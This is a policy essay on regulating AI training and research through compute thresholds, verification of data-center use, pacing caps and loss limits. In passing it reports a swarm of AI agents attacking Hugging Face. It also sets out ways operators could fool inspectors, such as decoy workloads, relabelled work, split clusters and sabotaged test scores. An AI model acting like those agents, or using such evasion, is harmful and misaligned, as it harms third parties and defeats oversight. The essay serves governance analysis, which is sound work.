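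### What a declaration cannot show

Counting chips in a declared building is fairly simple. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start immediately, using visits and security cameras, if governments let them in. The cameras would mainly confirm that no one removes chips.

But a forbidden training run doesn't change the count. In the 90 days between two updates of the register, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed could complete more than 380 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The electricity bill might not look unusual either, because serving millions of users can also keep the chips busy day and night.

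The MIRI draft therefore adds continuous monitoring of how the chips are used. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes methods under study, including tapping the network inside a data center and rerunning randomly chosen pieces of its work. If such methods do not give inspectors enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

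## Training runs as the regulated object

Inspectors monitor the chips in a declared data center mainly to find out whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. The MIRI draft defines a run broadly, as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Nearly all developers use gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's errors. The rest of the phrase covers other methods, including any not yet invented.

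### Three limits

The draft sets limits at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Before anyone starts a run above 10^22, the state must give the Coalition Technical Body the training code, supervised access to the training data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. Before approving the run, American and Chinese inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

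Scher and colleagues also want this band to serve as an early warning. If a run of 10^23 FLOP produces a surprisingly capable model, the technical body learns that algorithms have improved despite the restrictions on research, and it can lower the limits.

The 10^23 FLOP limit applies to post-training and mainly concerns models that already exist. The draft counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Governments cannot recall published weights, but they can try to stop people from improving the model with another large run. Read literally, the limit also covers new models, so a company could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP but use no more than 10^23 FLOP in any single run after that. Aggregation rules would need to specify whether several such runs count as one.

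It isn't always clear when pre-training ends. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov says that OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pre-training a model after taking intermediate versions from it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to decide whether this later training belongs to the original run or falls under the stricter post-training limit.

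Scher and colleagues propose that no training run exceed 10^24 FLOP unless the technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles. They set the limit slightly below the computation used to train leading models in August 2025, partly to allow for better algorithms. As a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

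### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the size of a pre-training run before it begins. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

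That is about three times the MIRI draft's upper limit.

The count also depends on the format of the numbers. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. The draft counts both the operations the chips perform and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, and uses the higher count.

A developer can't get under the draft's limit by changing number formats. Suppose a company performs 2 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers. This equals only 10^24 operations at 16 bits if the conversion depends on bit length, as it does in the draft's formula for rating chips, but the draft would still count 2 × 10^24 and ban the run. It would also ban a run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers, which it would convert to 1.2 × 10^24.

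Using shorter numbers lets a developer finish a training run sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 8-bit numbers and half the chips' rated speed. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would need about four years.

New chips could make the draft's limit on unmonitored clusters ambiguous. The draft defines an H100-equivalent either by 16-bit speed or by a score that multiplies speed by bit length. Both measures give the same result for the H100, which is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. But Nesov says that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If the score uses a chip's best format, a Rubin chip would count as 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents by score as by 16-bit speed, and a treaty would have to specify which measure applies.

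### What the European and Californian thresholds set off

Existing laws set higher thresholds than the MIRI draft and impose duties on companies that cross them, rather than prohibiting training. The European Union's AI Act counts systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as general-purpose AI "with systemic risk", as Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Providers of AI in this category must notify the European Commission, test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

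California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law counts both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid it by training with integer arithmetic.

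In California, developers that meet only the computation threshold have a light duty. They must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers", according to the National Law Review. They must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks and a fuller report on each model they release. The law does not set a standard that those procedures have to meet.

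| Threshold in FLOP | Where it appears | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | Advance report, approval by inspectors and monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI draft | Ban on post-training |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | Ban on any training run |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency report, with further duties for large companies |

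Unlike the MIRI draft, EU and California laws use a training run's total FLOP only to determine which models and developers their rules cover.

A fixed threshold can become too broad and too narrow at once. As companies spend more on computing, ordinary models cross the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models while staying below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year for this reason.

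### The case for regulating the run

Most of a model's abilities come from training. If governments act before training finishes, there is no dangerous model to steal, copy or misuse. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures.

Compute is a useful measure for regulating training runs. Casper (2025) cites Heim and Koessler's reasons: it correlates with capability and risk, it can be quantified, it is known early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold also exempts small developers who are far from the frontier.

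The claim that training creates capability holds up well if "training" includes more than pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures published in December 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different data and the capability tests used different settings. Still, they suggest that an agreement limited to pre-training would miss much of the improvement in capability.

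Even if a definition of training computation includes reinforcement learning, adding it to pre-training can give a misleading total. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's reasoning training for o1-high took less than a tenth of the computation used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet it had a large effect on capability. If a FLOP of reinforcement learning adds more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, two runs with the same total can produce very different models. Epoch AI warns that a future model could use a fraction of the computation in today's thresholds and still far exceed the abilities those thresholds were meant to catch.

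The MIRI draft partly addresses this by setting a lower limit for post-training, which treats each FLOP after pre-training as ten times as significant as one during it. Nobody has shown that ten is the right factor, and the right factor may change as methods improve.

Training compute correlates even more weakly with risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges that some models trained with a lot of compute may cause little concern, while some trained with little could be dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A limit on training would do little about that weakness, which has more to do with resistance to misuse than with capability.

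A developer can estimate fairly well how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Outsiders have to trust the developer or infer the total from the developer's chips, and experts who tried to infer it have been wrong about some of the world's most closely watched models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss in response to similar data from OpenAI. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), discussed whether companies could use loss to set common limits on development. Radar Digital reports that the post also said most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. backslashN quotes the post as saying that in many cases "they used considerably less".

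Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that the models below 10^26 FLOP included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". backslashN reports that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the programmer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison 2025). Nearly two years later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

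According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP on its own can miss highly capable models. McCandlish said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation, and that regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Computing power remains an important basis for research, in McCandlish's view, but much of the recent improvement has come from algorithms.

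Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would bring more Claude models under the law, but if developers keep finding ways to train with less computation, it will eventually miss important models too. A regulator might not notice, because companies usually keep the amount of computation they use secret from competitors.

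The disclosure is less of a problem for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a Claude model could use almost a hundred times that amount and still fit Anthropic's description. The disclosure is a greater problem for estimates of what a secret project could do. At half their rated 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about eight months, and 100,000 could do it in a little over three weeks. A determined government might be able to hide a site in that size range.

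backslashN argues that this is bad news for Plan A, which would make better algorithms public on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Another commenter on the thread, 2001zhaozhao, thinks that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so the planned pause could not last as long. Nesov is less worried. The word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 and that newer methods need only a third as much. Even then, someone would need 10^26 FLOP to match it. These figures are guesses, but they identify what matters for an agreement, which is how much computation the dangerous abilities require and how quickly that amount is falling.

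### How quickly a fixed limit loses its meaning

Estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, differ. Scher and colleagues use a threefold rate, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold a year.

If a model takes C FLOP today and the yearly factor is r, then after t years an equally capable model takes C / r^t. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, the two rates give very different results:

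| Years from now | FLOP needed at threefold a year | FLOP needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could train this model within the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit after about 4.2 years. At the sixfold rate, a developer could do so after 2.6 years, and after five years the run would be only slightly above the size at which monitoring begins.

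To keep the same ceiling on capability, the technical body would have to cut its training limits and the maximum size of unmonitored clusters at the same rate. At the sixfold annual rate, a cluster limit of sixteen H100s would fall to fewer than three after one year and less than half a chip after two.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That one invention equaled nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The technical body would have time to adjust to a steady decline in the computation needed, but it might not notice a jump until someone had used it.

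The rate of progress may have risen in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about the reason. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms.

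A low cap might hold up better than the table suggests, because many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, a developer confined to 10^24 FLOP would gain less from it. It is unclear how much less, and a treaty body would need data from the companies to find out.

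### Declarations and repeated work

Article VII of the MIRI draft lists possible ways to monitor how operators use their chips, including inspectors, cameras, declarations of what the chips are doing, reruns of some of that work, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

The operator would first declare what each group of chips did and when. Inspectors would then choose some of this work at random, repeat it on chips they trust, and compare the results. For a training run, they could start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check that the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, they could run the declared model on the same requests and compare its answers with the original ones.

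Inspectors don't need to repeat everything. If a fraction f of the declared pieces of work is false and they check n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If an operator uses 5 percent of the pieces to disguise forbidden training, 60 checks give the inspectors about a 95 percent chance of catching it.

This calculation assumes that repeating the work reliably exposes a false declaration. But chips can produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which a cheater may exploit. Inspectors also need access to code, data and weights that the company wants to keep secret. The START treaty is an encouraging precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

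Repeating declared work also doesn't reveal work that the operator left out. If the operator says that 2,000 chips were idle, inspectors have nothing to repeat. They therefore need an independent record of how busy the chips were. Cameras can't provide one because they don't show what a chip is computing.

### Measurements of power and networks

An electricity meter could provide part of that record. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results, then update the weights, so the power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Inference usually produces a different pattern because customers' requests arrive more irregularly.

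*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognizing training from power use on several control cases. Five of these were not training, including a program that sent inference requests in regular waves and a loop of calculations unrelated to AI. All three rules mistook all five for training in at least 97 percent of the recordings.

The paper also tested the three rules on less obvious forms of real training. All three detected a run even when unrelated work used half of the measured power. Two of them detected asynchronous training, in which the chips do not all wait for one another, in only 59 and 47 percent of recordings, while the third detected it in every recording.

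A more detailed sensor does not remove the ambiguity. According to the same paper, Gargiulo and Kulp found that a probe on a chip's circuit board, taking ten million readings a second, can detect when an algorithm updates a model's weights. But a decoy program can perform the update and discard the result. A positive reading shows that the chips are running operations in a pattern that looks like training, and inspectors would still have to find out whether the run produced a model. A government could run decoys every day to exhaust the inspectors.

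Another test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), checks an operator's declared workload against the electric current that a chip draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. As of late 2026, this research is still far from supporting routine inspections of a 100,000-chip building whose owner is trying to manipulate the sensor readings.

Network traffic may also help identify training. Scher and Thiergart rate using traffic between chips in the same server as moderately feasible within a year, but warn that it may not separate training from inference, since both spread work across neighboring chips. They consider the number of chips involved a less promising way to identify training. A cloud company can notice that one customer is using thousands of chips, but a government that controls a whole data center can break a large job into pieces that look harmless.

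Inspectors could instead restrict the network so that training becomes impractical. Data mostly moves forward through a model's layers during inference, while training also sends corrections backward. An operator could place the early layers on one group of chips and the later layers on another, linked by a connection that carries data only forward. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require custom networking equipment, and they are unsure whether an operator could get around it.

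A simpler restriction is to slow the links between groups of chips. Suppose two groups train a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange a 16-bit correction for each parameter after every step. Each exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes 64 seconds over a link of 25 gigabits per second, and training can require hundreds of thousands of steps. The same link would barely affect inference if each group could hold the whole model, because a page of text for a customer is only a few kilobytes. Larger models may need fast links between many chips even for inference, and training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the restriction.

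Article VII also lists mechanisms built into the chips, including one that would let the Executive Council disable the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add such features to existing chips in one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

### Why training increasingly looks like inference

Training was easiest to distinguish from inference when most training was pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights based on the scores. Producing the answers is inference. A company can do it on separate chips that receive new weights only occasionally, and most of the time those chips do the same kind of work as chips that serve customers.

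Epoch AI estimated that the computation used for reasoning training was increasing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training computation grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Inspectors who look for the regular rhythm of pre-training would then be looking for a shrinking share of developers' training.

The MIRI draft is also unclear about how to count this work. If generating the answers is part of the process that optimizes the model, the FLOP used count toward the limit. But a company could generate a large set of answers first, call this inference, and train on the best ones a month later. The training might take less than 10^22 FLOP and need no approval, even if generating the answers took a hundred times as much. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count the computation used to produce training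 data, and inspectors would have to trace where the data came from.

The draft's fallback is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. With the methods available in 2026, the technical body might have to choose between shutting down data centers that answer customers' requests and accepting that some of them could be used for training.

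## Research and development activity as the regulated object

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training runs leaves most of a developer's research unregulated. Before OpenAI trains a large model, its engineers compare algorithms in small experiments, generate and filter data, and use existing AI systems to write code. Each of these activities may use far less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which monitoring starts in the MIRI draft, but together they strongly affect how capable the next large model will be.

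A company that stopped its large runs but continued this work would keep accumulating better algorithms. In a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that this makes limits on individual models a poor way to slow AI. If China stole the accumulated algorithms, for example, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

Several proposals from the second half of 2026 therefore regulate the whole research and development (R&D) effort to improve models. They usually define the trigger as a share of a company's computation.

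### Calls to pace the frontier

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He did not propose halting training. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman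 and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Amodei's plan begins with evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of AI progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

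Limiting the rate of AI progress requires a way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing capacity. It does not attach limits to these measurements. In mid-November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggested a conditional version of pacing, in which companies would shift resources away from risky kinds of automated research only after crossing a danger threshold.

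At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the waiting period proposed for the law is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

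Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude models might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 90 days would total about 18 months, which is closer to the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in his first essay.

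### Logging, classifying and capping computation

The most detailed of these plans limits how much computation a company may spend on improving its models. Dean and Larsen published it for the AI Futures Project in November 2026 as *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

Each company would first log every job on its chips, including who started the job, which chips it used and for how long. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any AI agents that the job started. For inference jobs, it would include which model was used and whether the output later feeds into training.

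The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use both AI systems and people to classify the jobs. Work that improves capabilities at all counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. The company would separately estimate how much capacity was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires companies to publish, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated law with heavier penalties for false statements.

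Finally, companies would move computation away from capabilities work. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with invented figures:

| Use of computation | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer inference that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer inference | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
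| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work covers the first two rows, so its share falls from 66 to 20 percent. The company would earn more from its customers, which would offset some of the cost.

In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They mean a period in which AI systems improve their successors very rapidly. They call the estimate rough. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and that governments should use that time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

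The audit is the weakest part. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not work against companies trying to get around a cap. A company could do capabilities work on computers outside the audit, or describe it as something else. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even against such companies. If that means 6 percent of all computation, a company that reported using 15 percent for capabilities work could really be using 21 percent.

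Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research needs such an audit, even if the limit does not mention computation. For example, a company that promised to wait before using a new model could break that promise on unmonitored chips. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a compute cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more effect later.

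### What counts as capabilities work

A cap on capabilities work gives companies a reason to call their work something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still have this effect if companies relabel or rearrange their work. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

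Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject this option because it would stop companies from using their remaining computation for safety research or for serving customers, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They exclude some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave useful capabilities work uncounted. They also ignore activities that use very little computation.

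Suppose a safety team trains a model to notice and correct its own false statements, and the training makes it both more honest and better at programming. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the project counts as capabilities work, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting supports the same classification. Classifying it this way closes an obvious loophole, but the team must then compete for the capped 15 percent with everyone trying to build a stronger model. A company might well drop the project. Some of the most useful safety research also improves capabilities, because a method that makes a model do what people intend usually makes it more useful.

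The AI Futures Project's August post avoided the classification problem by relying on publication. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computation to serve outside customers and perhaps 25 percent for safety research, and they would have to publish the results and most of the code from that research. A company could still do capabilities research within the safety share, but it would do all the work and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid experiments on the company's best models to protect its secrets, which would make the safety work less relevant.

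A second borderline case is a programming tool that a company develops for customers and that its own engineers also use to build the next model. It looks like product development, but it speeds up research. Experts might well disagree about whether an auditor should count the computation used to develop the tool or only the computation used when the company's engineers run it. Westover and Sheffield say that if such disputes make the definition hard to apply, a regulator could count all product development instead of excluding it.

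Ignoring small computing jobs is a sensible way to limit record-keeping, but it leaves small experiments unregulated. A researcher can discover a much more efficient training method in such an experiment, and a cap on computation would barely slow that work.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limiting the result of pretraining instead of the resources spent on research. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its pretraining loss depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is:

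loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to each correct token)

Pachocki (2026) calls this number log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.69 means 50 percent.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and expects more to appear when OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Companies would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

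Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit does not weaken as algorithms improve. Under a loss limit of 0.70, a model that reached that loss with a tenth of the usual computation would still be at the limit.

The limit may not be far off. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Going from 0.904, roughly the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to 0.69 would take almost ten years at the earlier rate and about 16 months at the later one. But OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

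Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4, in the post that also disclosed how little computation most new Claude models had used. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes these drawbacks.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit on loss set in 2023, just below GPT-4's level, would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress that OpenAI made with reasoning models.

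Developers can also change a model's measured loss by altering how they train the model or format the test. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily raise its model's loss while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to manipulate than most measures, although a company could sabotage its model's performance on a known set of test data.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others.

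Companies' loss figures are also not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a word contributes 2 units of loss in total, a model that splits it into two tokens averages 1 per token, and one that splits it into four averages 0.5. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this is not hard. One way is to calculate each model's loss per character on the same text.

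### Banning kinds of research

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research by subject, however little computation it uses, so it covers small experiments that a cap on computation would not restrict. The subjects include better AI chips, more efficient training methods, and training on consumer hardware. The treaty's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision.

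Restricting AI research comes much closer to regulating ideas than restricting chips or data centers does. A mathematician who finds a faster training algorithm with pencil and paper could break the law by developing it further. The United States adopted a similar rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. AI research would be harder to contain, because far more people work on it and most of its uses are civilian.

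Scher and colleagues reply that a halt cannot last without restrictions on research. As algorithms improved, the limit on unmonitored clusters would soon have to fall below a single chip. Governments would then have to search homes for chips, which would also restrict people's freedom.

The objection about verification is harder to answer, because a banned experiment can run on a few chips and its result may fit on a page. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. These have a fair chance of exposing banned work at a company with hundreds of researchers, since some of them would probably object. A government could hide the work much more easily by choosing a small, loyal team. It would still need many chips to use a discovery at scale, so the checks on data centers would remain the main protection.

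### From a company pledge to a treaty

The computation logs are the best candidate for a treaty, because they fit the inspections that the MIRI draft and Plan A already propose. Inspectors can use a register of chips to work out how much computation a company's logs have to account for. If the register lists a million H100-equivalents and the logs cover 900,000, inspectors know to ask about the other 100,000.

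A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities work would not limit the total amount if the company kept adding chips. A company with a million H100-equivalents that cut this share from 66 to 15 percent would reduce its use from 660,000 to 150,000. If it then grew to five million, 15 percent would be 750,000, more than before the cap. A treaty would therefore need to set the cap in H100-equivalents or limit new chips. Applying the same percentage to American and Chinese companies would also preserve the large American lead in computing capacity, so China would have reason to demand a different formula.

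Secrecy is the greater obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the American evaluator extensive access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers. Chinese inspectors would want to see much the same evidence, but they might accept a narrower check in which inspectors from both countries examine the logs inside the data center and take out only the total for each category.

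A loss limit could serve as a second trigger for training runs that states already declare. Inspectors could test partly trained models on secret text from both governments and stop any run whose loss fell below the limit. Developers could not easily deliberately worsen a model's score on text they had never seen. The tests would not help inspectors find undeclared runs. The treaty would also need a separate limit on reinforcement learning.

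A waiting period is easy to write into a treaty but difficult to check on its own, because inspectors would need to know when each model finished training and what every copy of it was working on. A treaty would have to establish logs of both first.

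## Splitting below a threshold and the rules that add the parts together

A numerical limit applies to one unit of something, such as a training run or a cluster of chips. A party can try to stay under the limit by splitting, which means dividing the forbidden activity into pieces that are each small enough to be lawful. Drafters respond with aggregation rules, which add the pieces together before comparing the total with the limit.

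A developer can split a long training run into shorter ones, each starting from the weights the last one produced. An owner can spread a cluster over several buildings. A company can divide its work among affiliates (companies it controls or that share its owner). A project can also place its parts in different countries, so that no single government sees the whole.

### Ten small clusters instead of one large one

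The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored because they are slow. The time that a training run takes is:

time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of one chip × fraction of that speed achieved)

With the 8-bit numbers and half speed that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s achieve about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. If several such clusters could work together without losing any time, they would reach the draft's limits much sooner:

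| Clusters of sixteen | H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 10 | 160 | 17.5 hours | 73 days |
| 100 | 1,600 | 1.8 hours | 7.3 days |

Ten clusters would have cost about $5 million in 2025, which many companies could afford.

Combining clusters is more dangerous than splitting a run in time, because it removes the delay that the draft relies on. A developer with sixteen chips could describe two years of training as a hundred separate weekly runs, none above 10^22 FLOP, but the work would still take two years.

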